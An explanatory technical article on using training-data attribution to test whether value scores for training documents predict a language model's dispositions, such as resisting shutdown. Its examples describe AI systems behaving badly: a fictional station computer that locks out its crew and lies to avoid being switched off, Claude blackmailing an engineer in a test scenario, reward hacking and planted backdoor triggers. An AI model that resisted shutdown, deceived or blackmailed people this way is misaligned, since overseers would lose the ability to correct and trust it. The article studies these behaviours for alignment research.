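# Checking document value scores with training-data attribution

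## Document value scores, model dispositions and what attribution could add

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to the model's behaviour. Developers could use these methods to check document value scores, which are numbers or labels they can give to training documents for the values the documents express or how they depict AI. Developers who score documents hope the scores predict how a model will behave after training on those documents, and attribution offers a way to test this for each document.

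Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text, the corpus, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The corpus for a mid-sized research model may contain 500 billion tokens. Pretraining often ends with midtraining, a shorter stage on better or more specialised text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually with example conversations first and then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a grader prefers or that pass an automatic check.

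### What a score predicts

A document value score can come from people applying a written rubric, from a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) or from a larger language model acting as judge. Classifiers can already score a whole corpus. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier called SafeLM to score about 500 million documents on six levels, from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They treated documents scoring 3 or above as harmful, and these made up 5.5% of the tokens.

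A language-model judge can apply a rubric with several parts, as in *Introspective X Training* (2026), where the judge reasons about each document, writes a short critique on five dimensions and gives an integer score from 1 to 5. That rubric covers qualities such as writing style and density of facts, not values, but value scores would share one of its acknowledged weaknesses. Scores may not be calibrated consistently across documents or domains, so a 4 for a forum post may not mean the same as a 4 for a news article.

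Here is an invented case. A hobby writers' site carries a short story about the computer that runs a mining station. The computer learns that the crew plan to switch it off. It locks the control room, lies about a fault in the door and keeps itself running for two more days, until an engineer cuts the power by hand. At the inquiry she testifies that no machine should have had control of the doors. A judge with a short rubric, scoring each question from −2 (bad) to +2 (good), might return this:

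| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI accept human control? | −2 | It locks out the crew to avoid shutdown |
| Is the AI honest with people? | −2 | It lies about the door |
| Does the text side against misconduct by the AI? | +1 | The engineer condemns it and the crew win |
| Total | −3 | |

The total is a prediction that training on this story will make a model slightly more inclined to resist shutdown. But the story shows resistance failing and drawing blame, so a model might instead learn not to resist, or learn nothing beyond some vocabulary about mining. Rereading the story will not show which is right, because the prediction is about the effect of training on it.

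The prediction is about a disposition, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as resisting shutdown or giving harmful advice. One bad answer does not establish a disposition, so researchers measure the rate of the behavior, often over thousands of prompts.

### Evidence that documents about AI shape dispositions

Scoring documents for how they depict AI makes sense only if such text affects a model's dispositions. The main evidence that it does comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment that trained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

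For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with text resampled from the rest of the corpus. They trained two other models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the misaligned option (such as deceiving its overseers or seizing resources) or the aligned one. The documents included research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction.

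The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned action and one misaligned action written to be tempting. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and generated an average of nearly 2,800 synthetic documents per question in each direction. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the scenarios in the training text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

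| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | Same, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned-AI documents added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned-AI documents added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
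| Aligned-AI documents added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

In the base models, which had no post-training, the effects mostly ran in the direction that document value scores would predict. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions, and good examples lowered it by 36. Bad examples throughout pretraining raised it by only 6 points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others.

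Post-training changed this order. All the models went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and training on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model with misaligned-AI documents throughout its training chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, against 35% for the unfiltered model. A score that marked those documents as harmful would have had the wrong sign for the finished model. The model that saw such documents only in midtraining was still worse than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

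An approving portrayal of AI was not enough to produce the benefit either. In a side experiment, the researchers tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction with a kind AI character written in, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped far less than the scenario documents, although both would presumably score high on most rubrics.

The experiment used one training run per condition, so the variation between runs is unknown. A forced choice between two options is also limited evidence of what a model would do. Another limitation is that the post-training left out reinforcement learning.

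*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 follow-up from OpenAI, supplied that last part. The researchers used a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned-AI documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned-AI documents and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning post-training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training, so that any effect of the documents would be easier to see.

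The three models ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. The two document-trained models scored about the same on all but two of seven chat evaluations. The model trained on aligned-AI documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned-AI documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. On agentic evaluations, where the model acts through tools, average scores did not differ significantly.

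OpenAI's possible explanation is that documents on this topic make alignment more salient to the model whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. If so, a rubric that separates good AIs from bad ones measures the wrong property. However, the run used only about 340 million tokens of such text, and the effect might have lasted better with more.

### The dispute over pretraining and post-training

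A more general objection is that pretraining text hardly matters. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude 4, which behaved mostly like the assistant its training rewarded and very little like the Terminator. Even unwanted traits such as flattery seemed to come more from post-training than from internet text. The group also expected reinforcement learning to take a growing share of compute, though it concedes that nobody has shown that a training stage's share of compute matches its share of influence on the model's values.

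The essay discusses an experiment that seems to count against it, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents describing it as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a model that games its grader. Claude then hacked more, but even simple post-training directed at behaviour removed most of the tendency. The group considers any individual text "a drop in the ocean".

The best reply so far comes from Anthropic's attempt to explain why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had gaps because it consisted almost entirely of chat, so in agentic settings the model reverted to expectations from pretraining about how an AI in such a story would act. Misbehaviour in a related sabotage test was much more common when the AI in the scenario had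 a name other than Claude, which fits that account. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail.

The gains from such documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. This probably doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning and had no safety component.

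A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project essay suggested that post-training selects a character and pretraining supplies the model's expectations about what else such a character does. This fits much of the evidence, including the experiments by Minder and colleagues, who inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% then had little effect on how the models handled moral dilemmas, and the models trained with reflections from the start of pretraining stayed ahead at every share. However, they were ahead only when the post-training conversations matched the voice of the reflections.

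Post-training can do a lot by itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including outside the training domains. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says its method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that long reinforcement learning on capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment.

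The objection seems right about much everyday assistant behaviour but weaker for situations that post-training did not cover. It also means that a score can be right about the base model and wrong about the finished one, so anyone who checks a score has to specify which model's behaviour it is meant to predict.

### From whole selections to single documents

All these experiments change a large block of data and measure the total effect. The 14-point fall after filtering came from removing roughly 9% of a corpus, with praise of AI, complaints about it and neutral reporting all removed together, and perhaps partly from the text that replaced them. Suppose a developer removes 1,000 documents that scored −3 and the rate of shutdown resistance falls by ten points. A hundred of those documents may account for the whole fall. The score would then be wrong about the other 900, but the experiment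 would still look like a success.

Minder and colleagues come closer to testing a score, because they trained one model without the documents that SafeLM scored 3 or above for harmfulness. The model still ranked values much as the unfiltered model did, with learning and creativity near the top. A document's general harmfulness may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on how a model ranks values. But the result doesn't show whether the excluded documents had no effect or had effects that cancelled out.

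A text's effect on a model may also depend on more than its message. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the internal features behind this change, and found tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A judge that scores only the values in a text could easily give both versions the same score. The study tested only fine-tuning, so the difference may not hold in pretraining.

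The same gap affects claims about where a behaviour came from. Anthropic said the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil, in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* make that plausible, but they work by adding new documents and don't identify any of the old documents responsible.

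The removal counterfactual for a single document compares two models, one trained on the full corpus and the other trained without that document but otherwise the same way, by how often they show the disposition. If the model trained without the mining-station story resists shutdown less often, the story made the model more likely to resist. A correct score for the document should agree with this comparison.

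Nobody can test a whole corpus by removing one document at a time and retraining. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so doing this for 500 million documents would cost about $17.5 trillion at that rate. Random variation between runs would probably hide the effect of a single page anyway. Attribution methods instead use formulas to estimate a document's influence without retraining. Influence is how much a measured behaviour would change if the document had slightly more or less weight in training. Each document's influence is tiny, but that doesn't rule out the comparison, which requires a ranking of documents rather than large effects.

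Testing a document value score then means measuring a disposition, estimating how much individual documents influenced it, and checking whether the documents that most strengthened or weakened it have the expected scores. No published study appears to have done all of this for value scores of web documents, and Tice and colleagues list attribution as future work for their own models.

A pass would suggest that the score measures something that affects what a model learns, and would give a developer some reason to filter or reweight a corpus by it. It would be better to confirm the effect first by retraining without selected groups of documents. A failure is harder to interpret, because the rubric may have mis-scored the mining-station story, the attribution method may have misestimated the story's influence, or the prompts may have measured something other than a tendency to resist shutdown.

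## Turning a disposition into something attribution can measure

An attribution method needs a single number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Researchers measure a disposition as a rate over many sampled answers, but they can't differentiate that rate directly. They therefore replace it with a query, a set of prompts and completions (or some other measurable quantity) that stands for the disposition.

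The query enters the calculation in one place. Let θ stand for the parameters, f(θ) for the quantity the query measures and L(z, θ) for the model's loss on document z, meaning how badly it predicts the text. The standard estimate of the document's influence is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇ is a gradient, which gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest and the rate of that increase. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means giving the document more weight would raise f. Only ∇f depends on the disposition, so if f measures something else, even a perfect estimator will rank documents by their effect on that instead.

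### A single completion

The simplest query is the log-probability of one completion c after one prompt x:

f(θ) = log p(c | x; θ)

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of their queries, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this exchange but little or none of its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the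 most influential passage was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, followed by one about a man close to death in the desert.

A large model can give sensible results even with a crude query, at least in the examples the researchers chose to show. Developers who run attribution on a small model to save money can't rely on a crude query.

The problem arises because log-probability adds up over tokens. Suppose a developer wants to find documents that make a model willing to accept shutdown. She writes the prompt "We need to shut down the system tonight. Is that all right?" and the completion "Yes. Save any open files, close your programs and shut down the computer." Only the "Yes" expresses acceptance. The other dozen words are ordinary computer advice, and each adds a term to f. A help page on switching off a laptop makes those words more predictable, so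 it would rank high even though it contains no AI that could accept or resist shutdown. The mining station story is about this conflict, but it shares few words with the completion and might rank far below the help page.

### Averages, subtractions and pairs

One remedy is to use many completions and average their gradients:

∇f = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ log p(cₖ | xₖ; θ)

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) averages gradients over many completions to trace toxic language to pretraining text, because no single completion covers the many forms toxicity takes. The average is one gradient, so searching a corpus with it takes no more compute than searching with a single completion.

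Averaging removes accidents of wording, but it keeps whatever the completions have in common. A thousand conversations about shutdown all mention shutting something down, and the help page would still rank high. Coalson and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when their most influential documents turned out to be full of punctuation and words like "the". They responded by computing a second average over non-toxic completions and subtracting it:

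∇f = ḡ(trait) − ḡ(neutral)

where ḡ is the mean gradient over each set. What this removes depends on the neutral set. If the developer's neutral completions are recipes, the subtraction takes out common English words and leaves the computer vocabulary in place. She would do better with technicians discussing how to switch off laptops, servers and printers.

A stricter method is to pair completions that differ only in the trait:

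f(θ) = log p(c⁺ | x; θ) − log p(c⁻ | x; θ)

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used contrasts of this kind for grammar and facts, with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They computed an influence score for each sentence and subtracted one from the other. With the plain formula above, this gives the same result as putting the difference of log-probabilities into f. But they also scaled each gradient to unit length, as many attribution methods do, so the result depends on whether one subtracts before or after scaling.

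For shutdown, the developer might tell the model that its operators will replace it tonight, then compare the completions "I accept that decision" and "I reject that decision". The laptop page should affect both about equally, so it should no longer rank high. But documents about accepting and rejecting job offers or insurance claims may now rank high, so the developer needs many pairs with different wording, including some where the cooperative answer contains the negative word, such as "I won't stand in your way" against "I'll find a way to stay on".

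The position of the words in the query also matters. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a 1.5-billion-parameter model's planted habit of producing the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". He built one query from the word as it occurred in the model's real responses and another with the word placed at the start of a reply. He compared each with the gradient of the planted word by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across three training runs, the query from real responses scored 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, and the constructed one scored −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Some agreement is expected when both gradients come from the same word in similar positions, but the constructed query used the same word and showed no positive similarity.

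Nautiyal also tried a control with no query, ranking training steps only by the size of their gradients. Its hit rate for steps that had rewarded the planted word was more than four times chance, and it matched or beat the best query-based method in two of the three runs. This was a small reinforcement learning experiment, very different from one on web documents, but the control takes little compute and would be worth running on a pretraining corpus.

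### Completions weighted by a judge

Pairs need someone to write them, and the model might never say anything like either version. An alternative is to sample the model's own answers and let a judge decide how much each one counts. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice. They sampled 10 answers to each of 44 prompts, and a language model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average score for the same prompt and used the result as a weight:

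∇f = Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ) ∇ log p(cᵢⱼ | xᵢ; θ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of answer j to prompt i, and s̄ᵢ is the average score for that prompt. If four answers to a shutdown request score 9, 8, 2 and 1 for acceptance, their average is 5 and their weights are +4, +3, −3 and −4. The weights add up to zero, so whatever the answers share, such as being in English or mentioning a shutdown, largely cancels.

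This query comes closest to the disposition as researchers normally measure it. Apart from a constant factor, the sum estimates how the average judge score would change with the parameters, and reinforcement learning uses the same kind of sum to raise an average reward. The judge doesn't need to be differentiable, but its mistakes enter the query. A developer checking document value scores should use a different judge from the one that scored the documents, because errors shared by the query and the scores could look like agreement.

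### Concept Influence

All these queries work through the words that a model outputs. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the trait inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that goes with a trait, for instance by taking the average activations on text that shows the trait and subtracting the average on text that doesn't. If v is this direction and a(x; θ) the activations at a chosen layer, the query is

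f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

and the rest of the influence calculation stays the same. For shutdown, x would be answers to shutdown requests and v a direction that separates acceptance from resistance. The laptop page would rank high only if training on it moved the activations along v.

Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each on four datasets containing extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. A language-model judge scored the resulting models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). The queries used the fine-tuned model's answers that scored highest on the trait.

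The researchers ranked every training example with four methods, removed the examples at the top or bottom of each ranking, and retrained. They derived two of the methods from Concept Influence by dropping the Hessian and other terms that take a lot of compute. The times below are for 1,000 examples and exclude computing the Hessian.

| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | Effect of training on the log-probability of the answers | 1,161 |
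| Concept Influence | Effect of training on the activation along v | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activation along v for the training response, minus that for the model's own response | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activation along v for the training example | 57 |

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Removing its top-ranked examples lowered the evil score, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model more evil than one trained on everything. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave about 10. The shortcuts also did well on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the evaluation, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematics mistakes.

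The results for sycophancy differed slightly. Projection Difference came first on opinions and medical advice, but Concept Influence still beat the standard method on every dataset. In Llama, the standard method did worse than the methods that used a direction.

Kowal and colleagues attribute this to the standard query favouring superficial similarity. In their main example, the fine-tuned model was asked how to take revenge on someone. It recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law in passing. The researchers grouped the training examples by the features they activated in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. With the standard query, the most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence, they concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

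This result comes from one query, and the groups' labels are open to interpretation. A removal experiment on the opinions dataset supports it, though, because removing whole groups changed the evil score more when Concept Influence had chosen them. The paper also reports that the top group's influence was nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because the two methods measure different quantities.

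Both methods used the same approximation of the Hessian and differed only in the query, yet their scores correlated at just 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. The choice of query can evidently change much of the ranking.

The advantage was less clear on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of human-written assistant conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest also gave 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the standard method when they kept very little data, though the difference was within the error bars, and better when they kept more than 10%. All these evil scores are tiny on a 100-point scale,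 and the small subset may have done so well largely because a model needs few examples to learn to follow instructions.

The direction can also be found without naming a trait in advance. In a toy experiment, the researchers gave a 33-million-parameter model a hidden trigger for malicious output and compared its internal features with those of the original model. Using the new features as queries, they very reliably picked out the training examples that contained the trigger. However, half of all the examples contained it, which made the task easier than finding rare documents.

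### Concept directions and web documents

None of these experiments involved pretraining. In the closest work on web text, Vetter and colleagues searched for documents that activate features linked to misalignment. They ranked documents by a feature's average activation over each document's tokens, which is essentially Vector Filter. They call the result correlational, and the documents came from an open corpus that may not overlap with the models' undisclosed training data. As a check, they fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, and in 21 cases the feature became more active.

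Their work also shows why a direction needs testing before it becomes a query. They selected 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment and added each one to a model's activations, but only 25 made the model coherently misaligned. A direction labelled "accepts shutdown" might similarly have little to do with whether the model accepts shutdown. Adding it to the activations is a quick way to check.

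Vector Filter has a more basic problem as a check on document value scores. It measures a model's activations on a document, not the effect of training on it, so it is in effect another document classifier. If its ranking agrees with a value score, two classifiers agree about the content of the text, but the prediction about training remains untested. Concept Influence with the full gradient calculation avoids this problem, but it takes as much compute as the standard method.

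### Choosing the model and the prompts

The developer also has to choose which version of the model to compute gradients on. Grosse and colleagues took the shutdown refusal from a fine-tuned assistant but computed its influences on pretrained models, all smaller than the one the assistant was built on. They note that this can show which documents helped make such a refusal part of the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it rather than another answer.

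The base model is the natural place to start checking document value scores, because it was trained on the scored documents. But post-training can reverse a document's effect, as Tice and colleagues found for documents about misaligned AI, so influence estimated on the base model may have the wrong sign for the assistant. Querying the post-trained model is difficult because its parameters also reflect training on other data with other objectives. Grosse and colleagues left attribution across both stages to future work.

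A document's influence can also depend on the stage of pretraining. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a document may help to form an ability early on and add little once the model has it. If early stories about obedient robots taught a model to accept shutdown, their influence at the final checkpoint could be close to zero. Repeating the query at a few earlier checkpoints would show whether this had happened.

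Small prompt sets were enough in the fine-tuning studies. Paulo and colleagues got similar results with half of their 44 prompts, and Kowal and colleagues saw little difference between using the single most evil answer and using the top five. But those models had just learned a strong trait from a narrow dataset. Coalson and colleagues, who worked with a billion tokens of pretraining text, used 10,000 reference examples. A developer can check whether a prompt set is large enough by splitting it into random halves and comparing the rankings they produce.

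Some prompts should be kept out of the query and saved for testing. Otherwise, when the researcher later removes influential documents and retrains, any improvement might apply only to the prompts used to select those documents. Coalson and colleagues kept the query and test prompts separate. Paulo and colleagues found that queries built from one kind of question, such as everyday advice, worked reasonably well for other kinds. Matlin and colleagues would hold out whole task formats, because any one benchmark captures only one aspect of an ability. For shutdown, that could mean building the query from conversations and testing on tasks where the model could disable a shutdown script.

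### Behaviour that the model barely shows

No choice of prompts will help much if the model hardly ever shows the behaviour. If a model resists shutdown in one answer out of 1,000, a set of 440 sampled answers will usually contain no resistance. If every answer gets the same score, every judge weight is zero, and so is the query. Coalson and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to use their model's own completions. The toxic completions were too rare and too similar, so the team took examples from an existing benchmark.

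Written completions avoid the sampling problem, because a model assigns some probability to any text. But the formula will produce a ranking even if the model has learned nothing about the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues guard against this by checking that the model gives the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability than the incorrect one, and that a second model trained without the relevant documents does not. The first check takes very little compute, but the second takes a lot for a large model.

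Behaviour is also hard to attribute when nearly every response shows it. In Nautiyal's experiment, the planted word appeared in 82–93% of responses at the checkpoints he analysed. The average log-probability of a response, a measure of how fluent it was for the model, then predicted the word's presence at least as well as any of the gradient methods.

Matlin and colleagues give a related warning about performance close to chance. The unfiltered base model of Tice and colleagues chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the article questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model may firmly favor the misaligned option on some questions and the aligned option on others, which attribution could work with, or it may not have learned the distinction. Before using such questions as a query, the developer could ask each one with the options in both orders and drop those where the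 answer changes.

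## How influence is estimated

The gradient ∇f is the part of the influence formula that comes from the query. The rest describes how the model's parameters would change if a document were given more weight, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they approximate that change.

### Deriving the formula

Start with a model whose parameters θ* minimise the average loss over a corpus of N documents:

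J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one document z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters then depend on ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N has the same effect as deleting it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

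H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The parameters change in a way that lowers the loss on the document. The inverse Hessian makes this change large in directions where the loss on the whole corpus is nearly flat and small in directions where it curves steeply.

The last step is to see what this movement does to the query. Write L_q for −f. If f is the log-probability of a completion, L_q is the model's ordinary loss on that completion. By the chain rule, L_q changes at the rate −∇L_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). A fall in L_q means that the behaviour has become more likely, so the influence is this rate with its sign reversed:

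I(z) = ∇L_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the formula from the previous section, with the query's loss in place of f. A positive value means the document makes the behaviour more likely, and deleting the document would change f by about −I(z)/N.

Published formulas don't all follow this convention. As Sindlinger and colleagues point out, the 2017 paper by Koh and Liang that brought influence functions to deep learning reports the derivative for extra weight, which has the opposite sign. A developer who mixed up the two conventions would conclude that a good document value score was backwards. They can easily check the sign by using a document as its own query. Training on a text makes that text more likely, so the result should be positive.

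### What the Hessian changes

Suppose a model has only two parameters. One controls the punctuation of dialogue, which affects much of the corpus, so the loss curves steeply along it. The other controls whether a machine in a story lets people switch it off. Few documents involve that, so the loss is nearly flat along it. Let the Hessian be diag(10, 0.1).

The query, a set of answers in which an assistant refuses to shut down, has the loss gradient (1, 1). An interview transcript has the gradient (2, 0) because the model learns only punctuation from it. The mining-station story has the gradient (0, 0.5).

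| Document | Plain gradient product | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Interview transcript | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 / 10 = 0.2 |
| Mining-station story | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

The transcript is four times as influential as the story under the plain product, but the story is 25 times as influential as the transcript when the inverse Hessian is included.

This happens because training on other documents can reverse a parameter change. If the transcript moves the punctuation parameter, predictions get worse on every other text with dialogue, and training on those texts moves the parameter most of the way back. Hardly any text would reverse a change in the shutdown parameter. The inverse Hessian therefore gives less weight to features that all documents share, such as common words and formatting, and more to rare ones. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the same effect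 in work on steering a model's activations, where the correction favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

The correction matters for document value scores because a rubric is about rare content. Without it, the documents with the highest estimated influence may be the ones that look most like a chat.

Dividing by a tiny curvature also magnifies noise, so researchers add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the example, the two documents tie at λ = 3.2, and at λ = 10 the transcript is ahead again, with 0.10 against 0.05. When λ is very large, the ranking matches that of the plain gradient product. Anyone who compares influence scores with value scores should therefore report λ, and preferably try several values.

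### What the formula estimates in a real network

The derivation assumed that the model had reached a unique minimum. Language models have many equally good minima, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes the formula undefined or meaningless.

The usual fix replaces H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian. G is computed as if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters near their current values, and it never has negative curvature. But it is not obvious what the modified formula estimates.

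Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining to five sources. Three of them are differences in the question:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
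- Further training would improve the model on all its data, which has nothing to do with the deleted example.

The other two are ordinary errors that come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving the equations only approximately. In the paper's experiments, the three differences in the question being answered accounted for most of the mismatch.

The researchers trained several networks, deleted one random training example at a time and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation was −0.55 when they retrained from scratch and 0.22 when they retrained from the trained parameters. For ResNet-20, a larger image classifier, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02.

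The same estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.81 with a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ D(θ, θˢ; xᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they have converged. D measures how far the new predictions on each training input xᵢ are from those of the trained model, and the last term penalises moving the parameters. For the mining-station story, this means adjusting the trained model to predict the story slightly better while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed, then checking whether it resists shutdown more.

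That differs from the removal counterfactual, where the story is missing throughout training. Bae and colleagues argue that the substitute is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples and the effect of extra training is only a nuisance.

Their defence is weaker for document value scores, because a score predicts what training on a document does. If an early story changed how the model learned from thousands of later ones, making a small change to the finished model would probably not reveal it. Grosse and colleagues, who used the repaired formula on large language models, expect it to miss events like the formation of complex circuits or a general rearrangement of the model's internal representations.

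### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The simplest method leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the query's gradient and each document's gradient at the final checkpoint. This assumes that curvature is the same in every direction, so the interview transcript gets the highest score. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few unusual documents also get too much credit for almost any query because their gradients are very large.

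TracIn is a version of this method that covers more of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) first defines a document's idealized influence as the total fall in the query's loss over all the training steps that used the document. If every step uses one document, the influences of all documents add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

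Nobody can record this for a query that they think of only after training, so the method approximates it. A training step on document z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. The query's loss then falls by about η∇L_q · ∇L(z). TracIn evaluates this product at a few saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ and adds up the results:

I(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L_q(θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

The derivation assumes that the model trains on each document once between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. A pretraining run may use a document only once, in which case most terms in the sum come from checkpoints where the model was not training on it. The score is then better understood as the effect that training on the document would have had at each checkpoint, added together. Under this interpretation, it also applies to documents outside the corpus.

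For checking value scores, the checkpoint formula has the advantage of giving two identical documents the same score, as a judge applying a rubric should. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that adding up the actual training steps would almost certainly give them different scores, because the model trained on them at different times.

Influence estimates depend on which checkpoints are used. Pruthi and colleagues tested an image classifier with deliberately mislabelled training pictures and found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint, and more of the mislabelled trucks with a later one. In another experiment, estimates from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than estimates from the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

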